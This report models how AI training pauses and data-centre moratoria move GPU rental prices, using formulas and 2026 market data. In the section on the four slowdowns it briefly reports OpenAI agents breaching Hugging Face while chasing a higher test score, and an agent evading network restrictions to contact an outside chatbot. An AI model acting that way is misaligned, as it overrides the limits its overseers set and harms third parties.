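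As a result, reserved chips can sit idle while list prices stay the same. The customer is still paying the owner, who may have no right to rent the chips to anyone else. Cutting the list price would attract few new customers and encourage existing ones to ask for the same discount. Something similar happened early in the Covid-19 pandemic. In SiliconANGLE's *Cloud elasticity is key to meeting customer demands during pandemic* (2020), the cloud economist Corey Quinn described companies whose customers had disappeared but whose infrastructure spending had not changed.

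Developers may also choose to keep idle chips if they expect training to restart. Keeping a GPU rented at $2 an hour through a six-week pause costs about $2,000, but a developer that gives it up may have to pay more later or wait for a replacement. If the developer would need the GPU for a year after the pause, keeping it is cheaper if a replacement would cost more than about 23 cents an hour extra. For a six-month pause, the difference would have to be about $1 an hour. Subletting the GPU at $1.38 an hour would cut the loss over six weeks to about $625, provided the developer can get the chip back on time.

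Owners who expect rents to recover will likewise offer short contracts at a discount rather than lock in low rents for three years. A three-year rent should roughly match the average spot rent the two sides expect over the term. If a pause lowers spot rents by 31% for six weeks and they then recover fully, the three-year rent should fall by only about 1%. Long-contract prices are therefore a better guide to how long traders expect a slowdown to last than to how much compute it has freed today.

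### How far rents can fall

Operating cost sets a floor under rents. Suppose a GPU, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its electricity costs about 11 cents an hour. If switching it off would also save 20 cents an hour in maintenance and staff, the owner is better off renting it out at any price above 31 cents an hour. Rents that started at $2 an hour would have to fall by about 85% to reach that floor.

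The purchase price and the interest on any loan do not affect this floor, because the owner owes them whether the GPU runs or not. A neocloud that bought its chips with debt needs cash and may accept lower rents than a richer competitor. If low rents bankrupt it, the chips can still stay on the market, because whoever takes them over will also do better by renting them out than by leaving them idle.

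The formula stops working close to the floor, because owners switch off chips in large numbers. The supply elasticity rises sharply, so further falls in demand lower utilisation rather than rents. Older GPUs reach the floor first, since they do less computing per unit of electricity and customers pay less for them. Some owners will switch chips off before rents reach the floor, for example to save wear on the equipment or to avoid undercutting their own long-term contracts.

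Rents can fall a long way without a slowdown. Techzine reports Cast AI's finding that one type of H100 rental was 88% cheaper in September 2025 than in January 2024. Cast AI sells software for reducing cloud bills, so it has an interest in showing how much customers can save. Still, because rents can fall this much anyway, a drop during a slowdown would be weak evidence that the slowdown caused it.

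### Paid-for chips and working chips

Owners often describe their data centres as full when customers have paid for nearly all the GPUs, even if many of those GPUs are idle. For example, if customers have reserved 9,500 of a data centre's 10,000 GPUs and are running jobs on 7,600, it is 95% sold but its utilisation is 76%. If a training pause then idles a quarter of the busy GPUs, utilisation falls to 57% while the share sold stays at 95%.

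GPU-hours with a job running are also a poor measure of how much computing the chips perform, because a GPU may be doing very little while a job runs. *Agora* (2025), a proposal for charging customers by what they consume, found that jobs on the same hardware at the same hourly rate differed by up to 45 times in their use of a particular resource.

New renters may use chips less productively than the firms they replace. *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies* (Brand, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) covers over a billion rented virtual machines used by nearly 100,000 firms, and finds large and lasting differences in how productively firms used them. New customers' productivity rose by 33% in their first year but took four years to level off. The study covers ordinary processors, but GPUs are probably no easier to use well. If start-ups rent the chips that a frontier developer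 has given up, utilisation could recover fully while the amount of useful computing stays lower.

### The end of Ethereum mining

One large use of GPUs disappeared almost overnight in September 2022, when the cryptocurrency network Ethereum switched to proof of stake. Until then, people had mined its coins on GPUs. Under proof of stake, participants put up coins as a deposit instead of mining. Hull and Sattath cite an estimate that Ethereum's electricity use fell by more than 99.988%.

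Miners could move their GPUs to smaller cryptocurrencies, but the total payouts of these were roughly fixed, like Bitcoin's, so each GPU that joined reduced what the others earned. If Ethereum had provided 90% of all income from GPU mining and every machine had moved, earnings per GPU would have fallen by 90%. A miner who had been spending a quarter of the old earnings on electricity would then have lost money by continuing. Because of this operating-cost floor, a sudden loss of demand can leave most of the affected machines idle when the remaining uses are small.

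The effect on GPU prices is much harder to isolate. Graphics cards had been getting cheaper for months before the switch, as the price of Ethereum's coin fell and a long shortage of cards eased. Miners also knew the switch was coming, so many could sell their cards early. Comparing prices just before and just after September would leave out the effect of any early sales, while comparing the start and end of 2022 would include price falls that had other causes.

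An AI training pause should idle far fewer chips than the end of Ethereum mining did. Ethereum mining ended for good, so miners had no reason to keep their cards for a restart. Many of the cards also had too little memory to run large AI models, whereas the GPUs in a training cluster can usually serve customers or run experiments. As with Ethereum, anyone who knows the date of a pause in advance can act before it, so some of the fall in rents may come before training stops.

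### When a moratorium restricts supply

A moratorium on new data centres pushes rents the other way. Demand keeps growing while the stock of working chips does not, and the same formula applies with growth in place of loss:

new price ÷ old price = (growth in demand ÷ growth in capacity)<sup>1/(e + s)</sup>

If demand at a given rent triples every year and capacity stays fixed, customers will want 73% more GPU-hours at the old rent after six months. Owners may be able to supply some extra hours, for example by keeping old chips in service. With a supply elasticity of 0.1, rents rise by 65% if the demand elasticity is 1 and by 150% if it is 0.5. If owners cannot supply any extra hours, rents rise by 73% and 200% respectively.

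The same relationship appears in electricity markets. *Certificates without Electrons* (2026), which studies AI's power consumption, finds that the effect of extra demand on prices depends on how flexible supply is. Under a moratorium, compute supply would eventually be almost fixed, though probably not from the first day. A ban on new permits would still let builders finish the sites they had started, and owners could replace old chips with faster ones in existing buildings. Rents would then rise more slowly than in the example.

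A government could also impose a moratorium and a training halt together. If the halt removed 20% of demand and capacity stayed fixed, rents would fall at first. They would return to their old level in about eleven weeks if the remaining demand tripled every year, or about seventeen weeks if it doubled. They would keep rising after that.

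## What happened to prices during the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their frontier training twice in the second half of 2026. Compute rents were rising during the first three slowdowns. During the fourth, when Anthropic was delaying a pretraining run in November, the main indices fell slightly, but by much less than rents had fallen in May and June, before any of the slowdowns began. The slowdowns covered only part of each company's work and probably freed too little compute to visibly affect rents, which were already swinging widely for other reasons.

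### The four slowdowns

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (30 July 2026). *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's later account of preparing the model GPT-6 Astra for release, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

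Anthropic announced its first slowdown on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these temporary changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Unpredictable pauses are also harder to study, because nobody can start collecting data in advance.

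OpenAI's second pause was wider. The Press Trust of India reported that, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. This pause could therefore have reduced demand for inference as well as training.

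Anthropic's second slowdown was the six-week delay to pretraining. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. Some came from the pretraining and reinforcement learning teams, so their usual experiments may have slowed too, although their new projects also need compute. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic said that no security incident caused the delay and that it would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

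| Developer | What it slowed | Length | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second | By 30 July, with details on 18 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | By 25 September |
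| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | 26 October in its prospectus, 30 November in an essay |

The last date matters because most news outlets treated the delay as new on 30 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus, five weeks earlier, about a delay of "more than a month". Comparing rents just before and after 30 November would therefore cover the wrong weeks.

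### What the price indices measure

Most large rental deals are private, so each index provider sees only part of the market. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, surveys more than 100 neoclouds, buyers and sellers every month about the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract. Its *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that the firm reports the 25th-to-75th percentile range and checks it against real transactions, including some it arranges itself. Rents on one-year contracts react quickly to a shortage because these contracts attract both smaller customers and large buyers who have run out of capacity elsewhere. But a monthly survey can easily miss the effect of a two-week pause.

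Ornn tracks hourly rents for several Nvidia chips, including on-demand rents. According to the product list for Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, the company publishes daily rent indices for six GPU models, with separate neocloud and hyperscaler versions for the H100 and the older A100. Daily figures are better suited to a short event, but SemiAnalysis found that owners usually leave an on-demand price unchanged until utilisation becomes very high or very low. The advertised price then stays flat for a long time and jumps. During a short pause, owners might have more idle chips and still charge the same rent.

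Advertised prices can also differ a lot from what customers pay. In mid-October, an index of neocloud transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised figure was 29% higher in the same week. An analyst who switched from one measure to the other between two dates could mistake this gap for a large rise or fall in prices.

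Platts, a price-reporting agency best known for commodities such as oil, launched daily GPU prices in December, too late to cover most of the 2026 slowdowns. Its parent, S&P Global Energy, describes 16 assessments for the United States, covering four Nvidia chips, on-demand and interruptible service, and prices per GPU-hour and per million tokens. The assessments use data from neoclouds and so far cover only spot prices, according to Interfax's *Платts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ*.

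### Rents up to October

The table lists the main price reports in date order. The reports cover different chips and contracts, so only figures for the same chip on the same terms can be compared over time.

| Date | Chip and terms | Rent per GPU-hour, or change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100, one-year contract | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | H100, one-year contract | $2.35 |
| May | H200, hourly | From $7 to about $4 in three weeks |
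| 30 May | B200, hourly | $6.11 |
| 21 June | B200, hourly | $4.22 |
| Mid-October | H100, neocloud transactions | $2.74 |
| 23 October | H200, B200 and H100, hourly | Up 160%, 120% and 35% since January |
| Late October | B300, hourly | $7.72 |
| 8 to 24 November | B200, on-demand | Down 8.8% |
| 24 November | B300, hourly | $7.19 |
| 25 November | B200 and B300, SpaceX's offers for small clusters | From $15–15.50 to $10–12 |

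Nvidia's Hopper chips, the H100 and H200, preceded its Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300. SemiAnalysis reported that H100 rents on one-year contracts rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, although before late 2025 most people in the industry had expected Hopper rents to fall sharply as Blackwell chips arrived. It attributed the rise to demand for coding agents, image and video generation and open models. A memory shortage also limited supply by raising server prices, which led some operators to delay or abandon new installations. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

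Rents then fell without any training pause. BeInCrypto's *Nvidia's Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper* reported that H200 rents on Ornn's index dropped from $7 to about $4 in three weeks in May. B200 rents peaked at the end of May and fell 31% in the next 22 days. These figures are the most useful in the series for judging later events because they show how far rents can move in three weeks when no frontier developer has announced a slowdown.

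Rents rose again from August to October, while OpenAI and Anthropic were pausing parts of their training. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that between January and 23 October rents rose 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200, figures that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took from Ornn's data. These gains do not show directly how much rents had recovered from June, but January prices allow a rough estimate. One-year H100 rents were about $2 in late January. The H200 is an H100 with more memory and the B200 is a faster chip, so both should have rented for at least that much. The H200 would then have reached at least $5.20 by 23 October, well above its price in late May, and the B200 at least $4.40, compared with $4.22 on 21 June.

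Other accounts of the year's gains seem inconsistent because they cover different periods. The H100 was up 35% since January, but the mid-October transaction price of $2.74 was 61% above SemiAnalysis's low of $1.70 in October 2025. The difference comes partly from comparing two measures and partly from the extra three months. If B200 rents had only returned to their May peak, the gain would be 45% counted from the June low and zero counted from the peak. The gain also depends on the end date. If the B200 was still 120% above its January level on 8 November, the fall over the next 16 days reduced the gain to about 100%.

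Rents rose from August to October, so the pauses did not cause a large fall that lasted into late October, unless some other change more than offset it. The pauses may still have slowed the rise.

### The conflicting reports of November and December

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). She also said that B300 rents had risen by more than 60% since the chip's introduction.

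The Information gave a very different account on 30 November in *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* relays its main findings. An executive at a company that sells AI inference said rents on multi-year leases for some of Nvidia's most advanced server chips had fallen by 30% to 40% in recent weeks. Eugene Cheah, who runs the start-up Featherless AI, had just agreed three- to five-year leases on two types of Blackwell chip at up to 20% below October's average. At an event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

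Both accounts could be accurate because they cover different periods. A customer who signed a Hopper contract two or three years ago may have to pay more to renew it even if rents have dropped since October. Likewise, B300 rents can be 60% above their launch level and 7% below last month's. Nvidia has an interest in choosing the longer comparison, and "up to twice" describes the largest increase, not a typical one. One unnamed executive is also weak evidence for a fall of 30% to 40%, and the people at a trading event are not a random sample of the market.

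A six-week training pause also doesn't explain the reported fall in multi-year rents well, because it should barely change a three-year rent. Ornn's on-demand B200 rents fell by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, less than the discounts reported on long contracts. Large discounts on long contracts suggest that sellers expected plenty of chips for years, or needed secure income quickly to satisfy their lenders.

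SpaceX's price cuts received the most attention. On 25 November, SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had reduced its asking price for B200 and B300 chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that the cut applied to spot offers for small, short-term clusters, not to SpaceX's long contracts. The often-quoted 35% cut compares the highest old price with the lowest new one. The midpoint of the price range fell by 28%.

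Five weeks earlier, Elon Musk had in effect told investors that companies were "hounding" SpaceX for more compute. Waters (2026), in *The Pump Before the Dump*, treats the later discount as proof that the demand was not there. The new prices weaken that argument, because even after the cut SpaceX was asking at least 39% more than the $7.19 an hour that one index listed for the B300 that week. Its offers may have included better networking or more convenient terms, but these were hardly distress prices. New Street Research, an investment research firm quoted by CafeF, thought SpaceX was bringing rates for small customers closer to what large ones such as Anthropic and Google already paid.

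According to the same SemiAnalysis note, SpaceX was also looking for a new tenant for about 50,000 H200s, which it offered at around $5 an hour from early 2027. IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026) reports that Anthropic executives had told analysts their agreement with SpaceX would not run beyond the second quarter of 2027. Musk replied that Anthropic would very probably keep renting and wanted more capacity. Anthropic's rental plans for mid-2027 have little to do with a pretraining run due to start in January.

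聯合新聞網's *周末鬼故事多一則？*, drawing on a TechCrunch report of 3 December, says that the index providers SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn all saw relatively stable GPU rents by early December. SemiAnalysis had recorded a fall similar to Ornn's in November, followed by a slight rebound. TechCrunch suggested that brokers were seeing a distribution problem, with some firms holding chips they did not need while others still wanted them. TechCrunch's main reservation was that the data came mostly from neoclouds, while hyperscalers dominate overall demand for GPUs.

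Two other reports are hard to reconcile with a glut. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) says that GPU rents rose that month. eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays* cites supply-chain sources who said that buyers placing new orders for B300s faced waits of 26 to 40 weeks. A queue for new chips can exist alongside a surplus of installed ones, particularly if the buyers in the queue ordered when rents were higher, but the queue is still evidence against a general collapse in demand.

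Short-term Blackwell rents probably fell by between 5% and 10% in November, after more than doubling since January. Some sellers offered much larger discounts on long contracts. Renewal rents for older chips were still well above the rates customers had agreed to a few years before.

### Other causes of the November fall

A US export rule announced on 16 November is the best-supported explanation for at least part of the fall. The rule restricts overseas data centres that serve Chinese customers. Some operators then tried to sell or re-let chips they had bought for those customers, in discussions that covered thousands of B300s. Jack Duhamel, president of the GPU marketplace GPU Mart, linked the increase in listings directly to the rule, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*.

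Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) cites a reseller who said B300 rents in China had risen by nearly 10% since mid-November. The American index, by contrast, fell by about 7% from late October. A drop in worldwide demand for training would tend to lower rents in both places, whereas a rule that moves chips from Chinese customers to American ones should produce roughly this pattern. But one reseller's estimate is weak evidence, and the rule cannot explain any fall in rents before the market expected it. This matters because Ornn's 16-day period began eight days before the announcement.

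Tighter credit may also have pushed rents down. CoreWeave's bonds yielded close to 18% in late November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026). A neocloud that has to pay so much to borrow has a strong reason to accept a lower rent from a customer who will sign a long contract, since that contract can help it secure a loan. Over a longer period, expensive credit should push rents up, because neoclouds buy fewer chips.

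New supply was also arriving. Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and Observer reports that Google, Microsoft and Oracle were already running it. Jeff Pu of GF Securities projected global supply of 96,000 Rubin racks in 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Wanted 30,000 Nvidia Racks but May Get 20,000*. At 72 GPUs per rack, that is 6.9 million chips. Anyone signing a three-year lease on a B200 in November 2026 had to allow for competition from these chips. Expected supply explains a fall in multi-year rents much better than a six-week delay does.

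Weak growth in AI spending may have reduced what customers were willing to pay for GPUs. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that American businesses using Ramp increased their spending on tokens by 42% in July but by only 1.5% over August and September together. Spending rose by 1.65% in October, even though the average token price had fallen by 21%. EconoTimes reports a similar but later slowdown, with spending growing by 40% in October and 8% in November, when token use rose by 79% and average prices fell by 39%. The two sources' October figures differ so much that neither source is strong evidence about a single month.

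Over 2026 as a whole, H100 rents rose while token prices fell, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026), which draws on Axios. If both trends continue, a company that rents GPUs to sell tokens must eventually charge more, rent fewer chips or refuse to pay the higher rents, unless it serves more tokens with each chip.

The memory shortage had the opposite effect. Liu's *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable* describes how shortages of memory and other components quickly pushed up the price of Nvidia servers in the middle of the year. More expensive servers discourage new installations and help keep existing chips valuable. Any estimate of a pause's effect on rents must also separate that effect from this cost increase.

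Training delays may still have freed up some chips in November. 聯合新聞網 reports that one broker quoted by The Information had expected AI companies to start renting out clusters when they weren't training new models on them. But ordinary gaps between training runs also free up chips, and the broker did not connect the sales to Anthropic's delay.

### Share prices and the six-month lag

Investors reacted within a day to talk of a slowdown. On Monday 14 September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development, Nvidia's shares fell by 3%, AMD's by 4% and Intel's by 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by 11%, but investors had a separate reason to sell it, because Sam Altman had also said that OpenAI would not list its shares that year.

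These falls in share prices are weak evidence about GPU rents. Amodei had only made a proposal, and no developer had given up any chips because of it. A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so even a small chance of strict regulation can lower it without any change in current demand for GPUs. Intel fell twice as far as Nvidia, although it supplies far fewer of the chips used in frontier training. This suggests that investors were selling chipmakers broadly without working out which ones depended on training.

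Joel Brookhart, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, told the Los Angeles Times that there would not be "a material slowdown". A pause would delay the next models, but developers could keep serving customers with existing ones. His view fits the evidence on how readily developers can reuse training chips. But he was judging a limited pause, and his view might not hold for a long halt across the industry.

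Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay about the delay, WPXI reports. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day, which forced index funds to buy the stock, and that the delay was already in the prospectus. The rise therefore cannot show what investors thought of the pause, or how they expected it to affect the company's compute costs.

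A slowdown affects company accounts later than share prices. Counterpoint, a market research firm, expected the effects to appear in accounts after about six months, according to The Verge. That estimate is plausible because existing contracts keep rental income steady and Nvidia's customers wait 26 to 40 weeks for delivery. A customer that cancelled a new B300 order in September would therefore mostly reduce deliveries due from March 2027 onwards.

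Nvidia's record results for the quarter that ended on 25 October do not show whether the summer pauses reduced demand for chips. The quarter closed less than two months after OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run. Any drop in demand would be easier to find in new orders and cancellations than in revenue.

### What a sound event study would need

An event study compares a price after an event with an estimate of what the price would have been without it. To study a training pause, a researcher would need to know when the market learned of the pause and when the chips became available for other work. These dates can be weeks apart. Investors learned of Anthropic's delay in October, but the pretraining run was not due to start until November. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside the company can check the original start date or the new one.

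The researcher would also need to know how many chips each pause freed, excluding those the developer reused. Job records from the affected clusters would show this, and owners' utilisation figures would show whether more chips were sitting idle while the on-demand price stayed fixed. Without this data, a researcher who found no change in rental prices could not tell whether the market had absorbed the freed chips easily or never received any.

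A rough calculation suggests the effect might have been small. OpenAI used about 11% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates. If its first pause idled a quarter of its chips and it reused 80% of those for other work, market demand would have fallen by about 0.5%. The price formula then gives a fall in rents of 0.5% to 1.8%. Under the same assumptions, Anthropic's delay would have lowered rents by 0.4% to 1.3%.

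Changes this small would be very hard to detect. Suppose other events typically move rents by 10% up or down over the few weeks of a pause. Averaging over n separate pauses reduces that noise to 10% divided by the square root of n. A researcher would need 100 pauses for a 2% effect to be twice the remaining noise, and there were only four in 2026. The 10% is an assumption, but the 40% fall in H200 rents in May suggests it is not too high. Even an industry-wide halt that lowered rents by 31% would be difficult to distinguish from a month like that one in a single price series.

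Comparing rents for different types of GPU would help isolate the effect of a pause. Workstation GPUs such as Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 are poorly suited to frontier training, so a pause should affect them less than large connected clusters of B200s. If B200 rents fell by 5% while workstation rents stayed flat, the pause would be a more convincing explanation than a general fall in demand for AI. The comparison would be imperfect because some customers would switch from workstation GPUs to the cheaper B200s. Workstation rents would then fall too, making the effect of the pause look smaller than it was.

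Rival developers kept using compute while others paused, which makes the effect of the pauses on prices even harder to measure. Google, for example, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). November was also unusually ill-suited to an event study, because the export rule, Nvidia's results and Anthropic's stock-market debut all came between 16 and 19 November, and SemiAnalysis published its note on SpaceX the following week. A researcher could find a date to support almost any explanation for an 8.8% fall.

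If Anthropic starts its pretraining run in January 2027, that run may offer a slightly cleaner test. Demand should rise as the run begins, and the new Platts prices will provide daily figures from the weeks before it. Outsiders couldn't make much use of these figures unless Anthropic published the start date and the number of chips.

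## Would rival firms build more or less?

A training slowdown gives chip buyers reasons to build both less and more. Lower demand reduces the rent they can expect from a new chip, but when a leading developer slows down, its rivals have a chance to catch up, which may encourage them to build. Investors faced a similar conflict in October. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) describes them as worried about both overspending and falling behind rivals by spending too little.

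Whether a firm has more reason to build or to cut back depends largely on how it earns its return. A neocloud earns its money by renting out chips, so a fall in rental prices hurts it directly. A company that sells inference may gain from cheaper chips and rent more of them, as long as it has customers for the extra capacity. A frontier developer outside the slowdown may build even if its chips lose money for years, because a lead in capability could bring in customers later. Google earns money from renting out chips, selling inference and developing frontier models.

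### When a rival slows down

Economists study this kind of competition with race models, in which a firm's chance of winning depends on how much it spends compared with its rivals. In a simple version with two firms, a firm's chance equals its share of their total spending. To make the largest expected profit, it should spend

best spending = √(prize × rival's spending) − rival's spending

Suppose the prize is worth $400 billion. If the rival spends $225 billion, the firm should spend $75 billion, which gives it a 25% chance of winning. If the rival slows down and spends $100 billion, the firm should raise its own spending to $100 billion, because it now has a realistic chance. If the rival slows further and spends $25 billion, the firm should cut back to $75 billion, since that is enough for a 75% chance. In this model, a firm that is far behind builds more when the leader slows, while a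 firm that is level or ahead builds less.

The model uses an invented prize and only two firms, while real races have more. In real races, chips bought in earlier years also count, and they earn money from customers no matter who wins. Still, the model shows why rivals may respond to the same slowdown in opposite ways.

Which firms keep competing for the lead depends on which developers the slowdown covers. If only one of the five frontier developers slows down, the other four can try to overtake it. If all five slow down, only newcomers and firms in countries outside the agreement have a reason to build so they can take the lead.

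The length of the slowdown matters because new capacity takes months to arrive. The wait for new B300s in late 2026 was 26 to 40 weeks, so chips ordered on the first day of a six-week pause would have arrived months after it ended. Only a firm that already had chips could have used such a short pause to catch up.

Both incentives are stronger when people expect the slowdown to last. If everyone believes it will last three years, owners expect three years of lower rents and outsiders expect three years to catch up. Neither group has much reason to change its orders if everyone expects the slowdown to collapse within weeks.

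### The rent a new chip must earn

The break-even rent is the hourly rent that just covers a chip's purchase price, interest and running costs:

break-even rent = yearly capital charge ÷ (8,760 × utilisation) + hourly operating cost

Utilisation here is the share of the year's 8,760 hours for which the owner rents out the chip. The capital charge is the fixed yearly payment that would pay off the purchase, with interest, over the chip's life. For a price C, an interest rate i and a life of n years, it is C × i ÷ (1 − (1 + i)<sup>−n</sup>).

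Suppose a GPU and its share of the server, building and power connection cost $50,000. It lasts five years, and each rented hour costs $0.50 to run. At 12% interest the capital charge is about $13,870 a year, and at 18% it is about $15,990.

| Utilisation | Break-even rent at 12% interest | Break-even rent at 18% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $2.17 | $2.42 |
| 80% | $2.48 | $2.78 |
| 60% | $3.14 | $3.54 |
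| 40% | $4.46 | $5.06 |

A fall in utilisation from 80% to 60% raises the break-even rent by 66 cents at 12% interest, more than twice as much as a rise in the interest rate from 12% to 18% does. The break-even rent also depends on how long the chip lasts. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a review of technology companies' capital spending, quotes Alphabet, Google's parent, as giving its servers and networking equipment a useful life of six years. At 80% utilisation and 12% interest, a six-year life would lower the break-even rent to $2.24, while a three-year life would raise it to $3.47.

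The next table shows how long a slowdown must last to make buying a chip unprofitable. The buyer expected to earn $3 an hour at 80% utilisation. The slowdown starts the day the chip begins operating. Rents fall by 31% during the slowdown and recover fully when it ends. The averages give more weight to the early years, because money that arrives sooner is worth more.

| Length of slowdown | Average rent over five years, at 12% interest | Average rent over five years, at 18% interest |
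|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | $2.97 | $2.97 |
| One year | $2.77 | $2.75 |
| Three years | $2.38 | $2.35 |
| Rent needed to break even | $2.48 | $2.78 |

A six-week pause hardly matters to either buyer. A buyer who borrows at 12% also stays profitable through a one-year slowdown, but for one who borrows at 18%, a year is just long enough to turn a profit into a loss. Expensive credit therefore makes building much more sensitive to a slowdown.

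B300s rented for about $7 an hour in late November, far more than in these examples, and even a 31% fall would have left the rent near $5. But nobody buying a chip then could count on getting $7 for five years, because newer chips were on the way.

A chip can also be worth much more than its rent to a company with customers waiting. Anthropic averages almost $7 in revenue per dollar of serving costs. At that ratio, a GPU that cost $2.48 an hour would bring in about $17 an hour. Such a company has good reason to add chips while rents are falling, until it runs out of customers who will pay.

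### The value of waiting

A firm that doesn't know how long a slowdown will last can postpone its order until it finds out. Economists call the benefit of keeping this choice open the option value of waiting.

Suppose a $50,000 GPU will earn $62,000 over its life if the slowdown ends soon and $42,000 if it continues, in today's money and after running costs. If the two outcomes are equally likely, ordering now brings an average gain of $2,000. A firm that waits a year and orders only if the news is good has a 50% chance of gaining $12,000, which is worth about $5,400 today after discounting at 12% for the delay. The firm should wait, even though ordering now would be profitable on average.

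Competition can reverse this result. While the firm waits, a rival may win its customers or take its place in the delivery queue. If the delay would cost the firm more than about $7,500 per GPU when the market recovers, it should order now. A neocloud with no tenant lined up would probably lose less than that by waiting, but a developer that fears falling behind may lose much more.

### Contracts and intentions

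The largest buyers did not visibly cut spending during the pauses of 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. In January they expected to spend at least $640 billion over the year, and by October they expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion. Microsoft's forecast fell by $5 billion over the summer, but 聯合新聞網 reports that some outside suppliers had delivered capacity late and that the company had not changed its overall plan.

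Spending forecasts are plans that companies can revise every quarter. All four companies expected to spend more in 2027. Fitzgerald thought combined spending of $1 trillion was likely unless the industry seriously slowed its pace. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.16 trillion. SpaceX planned to spend $278 billion in 2027, more than three times its 2026 figure, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. Oracle expected its spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029.

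Purchase commitments are much firmer. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) defines them as contracts to buy servers, power or buildings later, which stay off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together have $1.9 trillion of purchase commitments and $1.3 trillion of leases that have not started, according to a Bloomberg count reported in Capital's *Giganții tehnologici au angajat peste 3.000 de miliarde de dolari*. The total overstates the AI capacity on the way because some leases run for 30 years and Alphabet and Amazon include future payments for licensed content.

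Alphabet's purchase commitments grew from $811 billion at the end of June (Chang, 2026, *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion*) to $924 billion three months later. OpenAI's first pause came between those dates, but contracts this large take months to negotiate, so the increase shows little about how Alphabet judged the pause.

El Espectador's *Alphabet alerta sobre riesgos de la IA mientras aumentan sus compromisos financieros* reports that Alphabet had another $98.5 billion in obligations that take effect only under certain conditions. For example, it may have to buy back up to $6.6 billion of AI chip systems from customers at prices agreed in advance. If chip prices fell during a slowdown, more customers would want to sell their systems back, and Alphabet would end up with the chips.

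Even the richest buyers now have less money to build through a long slump. Finance.ua reports that Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital spending) of negative $45.2 billion in the third quarter, compared with positive $36.4 billion a year earlier.

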